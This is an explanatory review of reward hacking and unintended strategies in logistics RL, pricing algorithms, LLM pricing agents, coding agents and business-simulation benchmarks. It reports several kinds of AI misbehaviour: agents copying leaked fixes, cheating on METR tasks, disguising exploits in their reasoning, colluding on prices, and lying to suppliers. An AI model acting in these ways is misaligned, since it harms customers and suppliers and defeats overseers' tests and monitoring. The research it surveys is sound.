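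Published dispatch methods contain similar rules. *Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles urgent orders first and postpones an order to the next round if no courier can take it. *Integrated Optimization of Automated Warehouse Operations and Last-Mile Transport* (2026) gives every order in a higher priority class a larger reward than any order in a lower one. Neither rule by itself limits how many rounds an order can wait.

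In *Late Autumn* (2026), language-model agents adapted a general fleet planner's code to one warehouse floor. Of the floor's 691 free cells, 470 lay in corridors one robot wide, where a robot that stopped to load blocked those behind it until it finished. In three separate campaigns, the agents found this bottleneck and arrived at the same two rules. The first gave robots leaving a corridor priority over robots entering it, and the second penalised jobs behind an occupied cell when assigning work. Together, the rules accounted for between 28% and 67% of those campaigns' gains. But the second rule could repeatedly delay goods at the far end of a busy corridor unless something else limits their wait.

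### When rewards for progress make the schedule worse

The clearest documented case of reward hacking in this area comes from the simulated workshop. Lassoued and colleagues wanted to minimise the makespan, the time taken to finish all the jobs. This is known only when the last job ends, and a single score after hundreds of decisions gives training little information about which of them were good. So they tried adding rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. With most of these shaped rewards, the policy found shortcuts that earned the intermediate rewards while the makespan got longer.

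Lassoued and colleagues went back to a single reward at the end, equal to the negative of the makespan. To make learning easier, the policy kept each scheduling rule for five decisions before choosing again. Across eight standard test problems, its average makespan was 2,860 time steps, compared with 2,908 for the best single rule on each problem. They give no figures for the rewards they abandoned, so it is unknown how much those rewards hurt performance.

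Such a shortcut can arise in a hypothetical workshop where five jobs each need an hour on a saw, and one of them then needs eight hours in an oven. Finishing all the work takes nine hours if the oven job goes through the saw first, and thirteen if it goes last. The reward is one point per finished job, and each hour of waiting reduces a point's value by 10%.

| Order on the saw | Hours at which jobs finish | Makespan | Reward |
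|---|---|---|---|
| Oven job first | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 9 hours | 3.17 |
| Oven job last | 1, 2, 3, 4, 13 | 13 hours | 3.35 |

Training on this reward would favour the slower schedule, because four early points are worth more than finishing the oven job sooner.

Engineers can avoid this by choosing intermediate rewards that add up to the original objective. *Topology-Aware and Highly Generalizable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Retrieval* (2025) uses such rewards for a storage system whose objective is to minimise total lateness. After each decision, the reward subtracts only the lateness added since the previous decision. An equivalent reward in the saw example would subtract one point for every hour in which work remains, giving −9 for the better schedule and −13 for the worse one.

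Another approach is to replace the objective with a smoother one. *SOAR* (2026) assigns orders and robots in warehouses and aims for a small makespan. Only the busiest robot determines the makespan, so training learns nothing from improvements to the others. SOAR instead bases its reward on

score = (average of each robot's active time to the power p)^(1/p)

where a lower score is better. As p grows, the score approaches the active time of the busiest robot. Suppose one plan keeps two robots active for 10 hours each and another keeps them active for 2 and 12 hours. The first plan finishes earlier. With p = 2, however, the scores are 10 and 8.6, which favours the wrong plan. With p = 10 they are 10 and 11.2, which favours the right one. But a high p also brings back the original difficulty, since the less busy robots again hardly affect the score.

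The charging experiment seems to contradict the lesson from the workshop. Bischoff and colleagues wanted to keep the average service time low, measured from an order's arrival to its completion. The policy they rewarded directly for low service time did by far the worst, averaging 4,898 seconds on weeks it had not trained on. A policy trained with a composite reward, which also counted queues and gave a bonus for keeping robots free while orders waited, averaged 589 seconds. A simple rule with no learning averaged 702 seconds.

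The direct reward was probably hard to learn from, because it is an average over every order completed so far and one charging decision hardly changes it. Its failure doesn't look like reward hacking, since the policy's own reward began to fall after about 200,000 training steps and never recovered.

The direct reward did have a loophole, though, because its average covered only completed orders. An order still in the queue did not yet count against the policy. Each simulated week ran until all its orders had gone through, so postponed orders counted eventually. Retraining with waiting orders included in the average would show whether the loophole mattered.

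### What live systems have reported

At DoorDash, Wu and colleagues gave the learned policy very little freedom. About every 20 seconds, it chooses one of five multipliers for each store, from 0.8 to 1.2, to scale the weight that the existing optimiser gives to speed. A low multiplier makes the optimiser more likely to batch orders, so that one courier carries several. The optimiser still makes the assignments within its own constraints.

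The policy's reward is

− average of (α × delivery time + β × extra courier time)

where the extra time is whatever a courier spends beyond the direct trip. Before the live test, Wu and colleagues used recorded data to check how different weights affected the policy. They chose α = 0.9 because this avoided a collapse towards either aggressive batching or speed. Checks of this kind can remove a lopsided strategy before any customer experiences it.

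They then ran a two-week experiment in about 4,000 regions, switching regions at random between the old and new systems every two hours. The share of batched orders rose by about half a percentage point, from 47.5%. Couriers' active time fell by 1.3 seconds per delivery, out of more than 19 minutes. Neither delivery time nor the share of deliveries at least 20 minutes late changed by a statistically significant amount. The lateness figure matters because the reward contains only averages, and an average can improve while a few customers wait much longer.

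Alibaba's system has far more to decide. By October 2025 it was ordering stock for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Its formula is

order = target stock − stock already held or on its way

or zero if that is negative. A neural network sets the target. The formula discourages large orders when the warehouse already has plenty, which Xie and colleagues call an obvious blunder. It is guidance and not a strict limit, since the network could in principle undo it by raising the target.

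Xie and colleagues compared the system's results in April 2025 with a simulation of the previous algorithms. Imported goods spent one day less in stock on average and domestic goods two days less, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out.

However, the stockout rate doesn't measure how many sales a policy misses. It counts the days that end without stock, because Alibaba can't directly observe how many more customers would have bought the product. Suppose demand is 10 units a day for nine days and 500 on the tenth, during a promotion. A policy that starts every day with 11 units runs out on only one day but misses 489 of 590 possible sales. A policy that runs one unit short on two ordinary days but meets the promotion in full misses only 2 sales, yet its stockout rate is twice as high.

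Alibaba's other measure, time in stock, can't correct this because it penalises only excess stock. For training, the company already estimates missing demand from the time a product ran out, so it could also score policies on estimated lost sales. Xie and colleagues do not report that their policy exploited the gap.

Odd behaviour in such a system is not always an unintended strategy. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) found that a learned ordering policy sometimes departed from the pattern of the best possible policy. These departures occurred in situations that seldom arose, so the reward had hardly shaped them and they did no harm in the paper's experiments. They could still make business partners distrust the system, especially if it broke a simple rule such as buying less when stock is higher.

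The developers of the two live systems report no unintended strategies in operation. This is weak evidence that such strategies don't occur. DoorDash's narrow set of choices may well prevent most of them, and checks before launch may remove others. But both papers have authors who work for the companies they describe, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their paper and similar ones about Amazon and JD.com omit many details for confidentiality. Failures in simulation are also easier to publish because they harm no customers.

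### How much do firms let the software decide?

MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies* reports on a survey of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. A logistics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Mecalux conducted the survey, which included questions about agentic AI, the industry's name for task agents and similar systems.

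| Decision made without human approval | Share of agentic uses |
|---|---|
| Inventory movements | 51% |
| Data corrections | 42% |
| Commitments to customers | 22% |
| Financial decisions | 12% |

These are shares of the uses that respondents described, not of all companies. Firms seem to delegate most where mistakes are easy to reverse. Moving a pallet back, for example, is easier than withdrawing a promise to a customer. In the most common form of oversight, the system acts within set limits while employees watch and can step in. That should work well for a robot blocking an aisle, but less well for the stranded carpet, because the average delay looks excellent and nothing prompts anyone to intervene.

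Mecalux sells warehouse technology, and MIT CTL's *MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics Launches Lab Supported by Mecalux* confirms that the company helped found the laboratory. The survey's adoption figures are also high, with 56% of organisations reporting that they use agentic AI at large scale or have fully integrated it into their work. MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* describes a survey of 1,000 senior executives by the consulting firm Capgemini, in which only 22% had piloted or implemented agents in their supply chains. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap is too large to treat 56% as a general estimate.

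Surveys also differ on how much automation companies expect. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 57% of companies expect AI to make or carry out more than a quarter of their warehouse decisions by 2028. Capgemini found that 25% of organisations expect fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025, and that 84% want people to keep authority to validate AI decisions.

Formal approval does not always show who made a decision. MIT CTL (2026) describes a program, built by the laboratory and Mecalux, that uses a form of artificial evolution to recommend stock levels for a network of warehouses. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it has in effect delegated the decisions to the program, but a survey of decisions made without approval would not count them.

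## Can systems told only to maximise profit learn to collude?

Warehouse software mostly deals with parcels and shelves, but pricing software deals with competitors, who react to its decisions. If a shop cuts the price of a kettle today, the shop across the road may cut its own price tomorrow, so the profit from the first cut depends on how the other shop responds.

Pricing is a very narrow task, since the software chooses one number to maximise its owner's profit. This makes it a good test of whether a system with a small objective and few possible actions can produce strategic behaviour, meaning behaviour selected for its effect on another party. Here that behaviour is collusion, where competitors keep prices high together at their customers' expense. Economists call collusion tacit if the competitors have no agreement. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it may not cover tacit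 collusion.

### Two programs and fifteen prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products, each costing 1 to make. In every period, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. It then receives both prices as input and its own firm's profit as a reward, and picks again. The programs can't communicate and start with no information about the market.

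If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of the customers is

share = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The firm's profit is (p₁ − 1) × share.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither firm can earn more in that period by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, 1.92, the two firms together earn as much as possible. The formula gives these profits:

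| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Firm 1 earns an extra 0.07 for one period by undercutting the monopoly price. But if the cut leads both firms to charge 1.47 for even one period, firm 1 loses 0.12. Undercutting is therefore profitable if the rival ignores it, but can easily lose money if the rival responds.

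The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. A situation here is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 rows and 15 columns. Each entry, Q, estimates the total future profit from choosing that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates one entry:

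new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + 0.95 × highest Q in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and the 0.95 makes later profits count slightly less. The next row depends on the price the rival has just charged, so over many updates the entry for a price cut comes to include the effects of the rival's usual response. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest entry, until the random choices have almost stopped.

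Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the programs closed. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average was between 70% and 90%. In 1,000 runs of the main experiment, which had two firms, the average was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When both programs in the main experiment settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78.

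### What a forced price cut revealed

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study in which programs with no memory and no interest in future profit restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did. Programs without memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, so nothing deters the rival from making one.

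To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program, still following its learned policy, typically cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

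Economists call the rival's price cut a punishment, a term that here refers only to the pattern of prices. A program that maximises only its own profit doesn't undercut its rival because it would gain less from the cut than it would lose from the punishment. When the forced cut was small, both programs then set prices below the forced price, which is hard to explain as a drift back to the old price.

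The return to high prices also matters, because both programs made random price cuts throughout training. If every cut had lowered prices for good, high prices would soon have disappeared. The programs' policies could restore high prices after a cut, so high prices persisted despite much random experimentation.

Two further experiments come close to the earlier test for strategic behaviour, which involves changing the score and then changing what the other party can perceive. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on future profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the programs closed only 16% of the gap, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding prices to the grid. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, the gains were again modest. High prices therefore depended on both future profit and the rival's ability to respond. This makes the behaviour strategic in the strict sense,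 even though the programs chose from only 15 possible prices.

Collusion harms customers whether or not the program's owner wanted it, but it is an unintended strategy only if the owner did not. Some shopkeepers would welcome a program that keeps prices high, while others want to compete honestly and would not knowingly have bought one.

### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public list showed which stations used it. The economists therefore searched each station's price record for a structural break, a sudden and lasting change in its pricing pattern. Most of the breaks they found came around the time the software spread.

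Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because its local market is already changing. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because a national decision is less likely to reflect conditions in one station's local market.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors, so the pattern suggests that it affected competition. Clark and Ershov, two of the economists, wrote that adoption "may have softened competition".

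The petrol study shows that margins rose after competing stations had both automated their pricing, but it can't show that the software learned to punish price cuts. A break in a station's pricing could have another cause, such as a new manager. Using headquarters decisions works only if brands that adopted the software made no other change at the same time that raised margins. Most importantly, nobody could make a station undercut a competitor and observe how the competitor's software responded. A fixed rule such as "match any cut within minutes" would also discourage price cuts, and in that case a person would have written the strategy.

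### Is it collusion or a failure to learn?

Critics of the simulations object first that the programs take too long to learn. With mid-range learning settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle on a strategy. If prices changed every five minutes, that would take about eight years, during which the programs would often charge random prices and lose money.

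Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and that a firm could train its software in simulation first. But the training transferred poorly. When they paired each trained program with a new partner, the share of the gap closed fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) also found prices above the competitive level even where experimenting was expensive.

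A deeper objection is that the programs may never have learned that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute seemingly collusive results to imperfect exploration. The paper distinguishes genuine collusion, where rewards and punishments sustain high prices, from spurious collusion, where the programs miss a profitable price cut. It classifies the lock-in at high prices in its own model as spurious.

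Spurious collusion can keep prices high for a very long time. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learning programs that can't remember past prices. With enough exploration, these programs should eventually reach the competitive outcome, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially when future profits count heavily.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza describe a third possibility, which they call spontaneous coupling. A Q-learning program updates its estimate of an action only when it takes that action. While two programs are undercutting each other, their estimates for undercutting fall, but their estimates for high prices stay near where they were when both last charged them. Both programs can then return to high prices at about the same time, although neither is punishing the other. Banchio and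 Mantegazza consider this a form of collusion. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) credits them with a theoretical limit on how much the programs can explore for it to occur.

These objections show that high prices can arise without punishment, but they don't explain the response to the forced price cut. A program that had failed to discover undercutting would not be expected to cut its own price by 13% and then raise it again. Still, in about half of the main experiment's sessions, at least one program was not making the best possible response to the other, although the average loss from this was only 0.2%.

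*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) shows that Q-learning can produce either kind. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one participant to deviate in the copy, and compared the rival's behaviour in the two versions. In Calvano and colleagues' pricing game, the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the deviator had, and the deviation lost money. In a simulated financial market, where traders collude by trading less aggressively, Q-learning programs closed 86% of the gap to the cartel outcome, but the rival did not react to the deviation, and the deviation was profitable. Random noise had made some aggressive trades look bad early in training, and the programs had stopped trying them.

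### Language models that set prices

The objection about training time doesn't apply to language models, because a firm can use one without training it on the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same simulated market. In each period, an agent received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous period. The agents couldn't send messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer program.

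Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. In the first, they added that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the second, they mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times, with 300 periods in each run.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, roughly halfway to the monopoly price. With the first, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the maximum. Neither sentence includes an instruction to charge high prices, so a shopkeeper could easily choose the first without knowing its effect. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits, which in theory should weaken collusion, made almost no difference.

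The result also holds for a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79.

Auctions gave a similar result. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same amount to both, and the winner paid its own bid. If they competed fully, both would bid the full value and earn nothing. When their instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, at the seller's expense. When the instructions instead mentioned that higher bids win more often, the average was 0.6%.

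### Do the models punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in two ways. First, they reset past runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Second, they found that an agent's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises this as evidence that the agents avoid price cuts partly because they anticipate retaliation.

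The experiment with the notes is good evidence that what an agent writes affects its prices. The evidence for the second finding is weaker. Tran and Yu point out that a firm interested only in this period's profit will also lower its price by about 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit that a rival cuts. They reproduced the statistical pattern with a model instructed to care only about the current period, so the pattern can't by itself show punishment.

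When Tran and Yu tested how untrained language models responded to a competitor's forced price cuts, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished the cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but did not when told to consider only current profit. Yet only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, but other models also wrote about price wars without starting them. A pricing agent's writing therefore does not reliably predict how it will respond when a competitor undercuts it.

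A language model's high prices also arise differently from those of the Q-learning programs. The model's network doesn't change during the 300 periods, so the experiment can shape its behaviour only through the notes and the price history. Fish and colleagues say it is still an open question what in the model's training makes it avoid price wars. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a selection step by repeatedly revising the agents' instructions to increase profit. Collusion became more stable, and the revised instructions also worked in new market configurations. A firm that keeps whichever instructions earn the most could select for collusion in the same way without meaning to.

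### The same profits, with and without punishment

Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning against three kinds of rival. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table describes the first training run against each kind of rival.

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Profit of two copies | If one copy cuts its price by 10% |
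|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed amount to cost | Near the competitive level | The other ignores the cut |
| A rival that repeats the model's last price | Keep the price high | 1.50 times the competitive level | The other ignores it, and the cut pays |
| A rival that often undercuts | Copy the rival's last price | 1.49 times the competitive level | The other matches it, and the cut loses money |

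The last two pairs charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, but only the third pair has a cartel that punishes cheating. The second model learned to keep its price high because its training rival would have copied any cut. When paired with its own copy, it still charges the high price, even though neither copy would respond to a cut by the other.

The punishment in the third case was fragile. Copies of the model enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs, and small price cuts were still profitable. The model never learned to respond with a costly price war, which was harsher and would have stopped its training rival from undercutting. In each run it tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu forced one response in ten to be a price war, the model learned it every time, but usually used it only in situations like those where they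 had forced it.

### When the sellers differ

Collusion is easier between two identical agents than between real competitors, which buy different software and give it different instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a similar market, mostly using the language model DeepSeek-R1. They told a patient agent to maximise profit over a long period and a short-sighted one to maximise it over a short period.

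| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

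Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. The figure for three sellers is surprising because more competition should lower prices, though those agents took longer to settle.

Keppo and colleagues measured prices but did not test whether the software punished price cuts. They argue that high prices harm customers whatever causes them, while Tran and Yu reply that a cartel and a misreading of the market need different remedies. Both points are sound. A regulator worried about petrol prices can start by measuring them, but only the software's response to a price cut can show whether it is behaving strategically.

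Firms can also collude by dividing markets between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model firms selling several products did this without communicating. Fish and colleagues also mention simulated shops in which language-model agents could contact each other and did so to collude.

### How fifteen actions allow so many strategies

A choice of 15 prices sounds like very little latitude, but a policy consists of more than one price. It specifies a price for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so the number of policies is

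15²²⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶⁴

A program that has no memory of past prices and always picks one price has just 15 policies. If it remembers a single period, it can also follow rules such as "charge 1.78 unless the other firm charged less". Removing the program's memory would therefore restrict its methods much more than reducing the number of prices. But memory is also useful to an honest seller, who may need to know what competitors charge.

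To collude, a pricing program needs a rival that responds to its prices, as well as memory. Against a rival that always charged 1.92, the program would earn the most by charging about 1.66 forever, and it would gain nothing from restraint or punishment. The gripper that misled its judges also depended on another party, since its reward came from their opinions. An arm that stacks boxes on pallets has no such party to influence, even if it can choose among far more movements than a pricing program has prices.

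Nobody can judge a pricing program's safety from its objective and list of actions alone. In the German markets with two petrol stations, margins didn't change when just one station adopted the software. They rose only when the competitor adopted it too, and the first station's owner could neither control that decision nor see it in the program.

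## What do language-model agents do with a narrow instruction?

A language-model agent told only to "make a profit" from a shop can set prices, write to suppliers, offer a rival a deal or leave a customer's complaint unanswered, while a pricing program can only set prices. The number of methods such a short instruction leaves open depends largely on whether the model chooses its own steps.

### One step or all of them

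A company could build a fixed workflow around a language model to repair a bug that makes a test fail. Ordinary software finds the faulty function, sends it to the model for correction, replaces the old function with the model's version and runs the test. The model can still do its one step badly, for instance by writing a function that returns the one answer the test expects. But it can't look elsewhere for a solution, because the workflow has no step for that.

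An agent receives the goal and chooses the steps. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, calls the software that runs the agent's tools the harness. The harness stops only when the model replies without requesting a tool, so the model also determines how long the job lasts.

Even a small set of tools leaves a great deal open. The coding agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) had five tools, with which they could list files, read a file, write a file, run the visible tests and submit. They could make up to 20 calls. An agent that submits with its last call and uses the other four tools before that has

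4¹⁹ ≈ 275 billion

possible orders of tools, before anyone counts the different things it could write in a file.

Nearly all of these sequences are useless, so random attempts would get nowhere. A language model starts instead from its training text, which includes a vast amount about how programmers work and where they keep things. When Gui asked the model GLM-5.3-Flash to fix a video decoder in the open-source project FFmpeg, the model recalled in its written reasoning that the project had already published a fix. It then tried to download the current version of the file. The task had not mentioned a published fix or where to find one.

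### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Researchers usually build repair tasks from bugs that people have already fixed. They reset a project to the version before the fix and give the agent a description of the bug. They then score the agent's work with hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one, so the objective is very narrow.

Its weak point is Git, the system in which most projects store their old versions. Resetting a project to an old version does not delete the later ones, so the finished repair may still be on the disk. If it is, an agent can pass the tests by finding and copying that repair, without solving the problem.

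While selecting hard tasks for training, Gui noticed agents searching for such leftovers, and then built a setting in which the search could not succeed. The setting contained no later versions of the code and had no network access, and the agents could read files but not change them. Eight models each attempted 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from Linux, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, served as a separate baseline.

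Agents typically made an honest attempt first and began to search when that stalled. They looked for later versions on other branches of the project, then deleted versions in Git's internal storage, then a newer copy anywhere on the disk. Agents tried some kind of search on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks, correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label to an image format, were easy. Claude Opus 4.8 only looked through installed packages on one task, which Gui considers normal because that task concerned the build configuration.

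Gui gives no overall percentage. The results record which kinds of attempt occurred at least once in three runs, so they can't show how often a model would search on a given try.

Searching for an existing fix is unwanted here because the task is meant to measure or train the ability to repair code. A programmer at work who did the same would be doing the job well, and Gui mentions no ban on it in the instructions. Sweeping the whole disk, Gui's most serious category, is a problem in ordinary work too, because on a programmer's own computer the same commands would reach private files, other projects and passwords.

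Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, provide the missing rates for three open models on a public set of 300 repair tasks. They ran each task three times under the standard instruction and three times with an added instruction to work only from the project the agent had received, without using published fixes, later versions, remembered solutions or stored copies. The agents had network access in all the runs shown here.

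| Model | Instruction | Passed | Attempted a shortcut | Passed with a shortcut's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Standard | 80.6% | 60.7% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | With prohibition | 73.4% | 14.2% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Standard | 87.7% | 84.7% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | With prohibition | 75.3% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Standard | 89.6% | 90.1% | 72.1% |
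| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | With prohibition | 76.9% | 13.8% | 5.7% |

Under the standard instruction, a shortcut helped in four out of five of Qwen's passes. This figure depends partly on what counts as a shortcut. Ludwig and colleagues include code that a model reconstructs from memory, while Gui treats using memory as honest work.

Shortcuts were much less useful on DeepSWE, a newer set of 113 tasks. Under the standard instruction with network access, the agents tried shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs, but at most 7.7% of runs passed with the help of one. A low rate of successful exploits can therefore simply mean that the agents looked for shortcuts and found none that worked.

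Gui believes the habit is a shortcut that models learned during training on tasks whose answers had leaked. Gui didn't train any models, so the study can't confirm this, but the explanation is plausible. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests produced reward hacking in all four models the researchers trained. This happened even when the training instructions didn't mention exploits and the models had only read documents describing the test system.

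### How much does a prohibition help?

Adding the prohibition paragraph worked well in Ludwig and colleagues' experiments. It lowered pass rates by 7 to 13 percentage points, but most of the lost passes had probably relied on copying. Switching off the network under the standard instruction lowered pass rates by about as much, and adding the prohibition when the network was already off hardly changed them.

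The low rates under the prohibition are less certain than the high ones. Three language models judged the complete logs by majority vote. People who checked a sample of Qwen's runs agreed with the models' judgments about attempts 95% of the time under the standard instruction with the network on, but less often under the prohibition.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) found that instructions had a much smaller effect. It gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut planted in each. On average, 57.1% of judgements classified the final solution as reward hacking, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction stressing that the results had to be valid lowered the rate by only 6.2 points (interval about 3 to 9.5).

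The wording may explain the difference. Ludwig and colleagues named the forbidden sources, whereas a model asked for valid results has to work out which methods are invalid. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only a guess until someone tries both instructions on the same tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) also suggests that clarity matters. On its programming tasks, all the models gamed the tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous, although it included only nine ambiguous problems.

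Agents sometimes use methods that their instructions explicitly forbid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, every instruction prohibited modifying or bypassing tests and writing code for particular test inputs. One of the visible tests was faulty, so agents could pass it only by violating the specification, and some did by returning the wrong answer that the test required. The experiments covered 20,111 agent sessions with six leading models. In a similar setting, Zhong and colleagues used contradictory tests, which GPT-5 also often passed despite instructions not to.

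A prohibition is even less effective if training rewards the behavior it forbids. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* tested instructions that ranged from requesting exploits to prohibiting them, while training always rewarded exploits. Prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. When exploits were prohibited, the models often wrote reasoning that hid or disguised them, so a developer who monitored only the reasoning could have missed them.

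### Eleven hours or more than 270?

Exploits also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of different lengths to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains.

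METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

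| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on a small number of long tasks. For several of these, discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

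The lowest figure is the most useful to a manager who wants to know which jobs the model will do as asked. It probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have properly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if the exploit had been unavailable. METR also notes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### A shop with one instruction

Software tests either pass or fail. A business also has a simple score, but it can raise that score at the expense of the people it deals with. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business roles, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this second version of the test added complications such as delayed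 deliveries and suppliers that try to exploit the agent.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September 2026. The balances are averages of six runs in which each model worked alone. Some of the conduct occurred in the arena, a separate version where several models run machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
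|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's written reasoning shows that it invented the number. This excludes mistakes about prices, which models often make.

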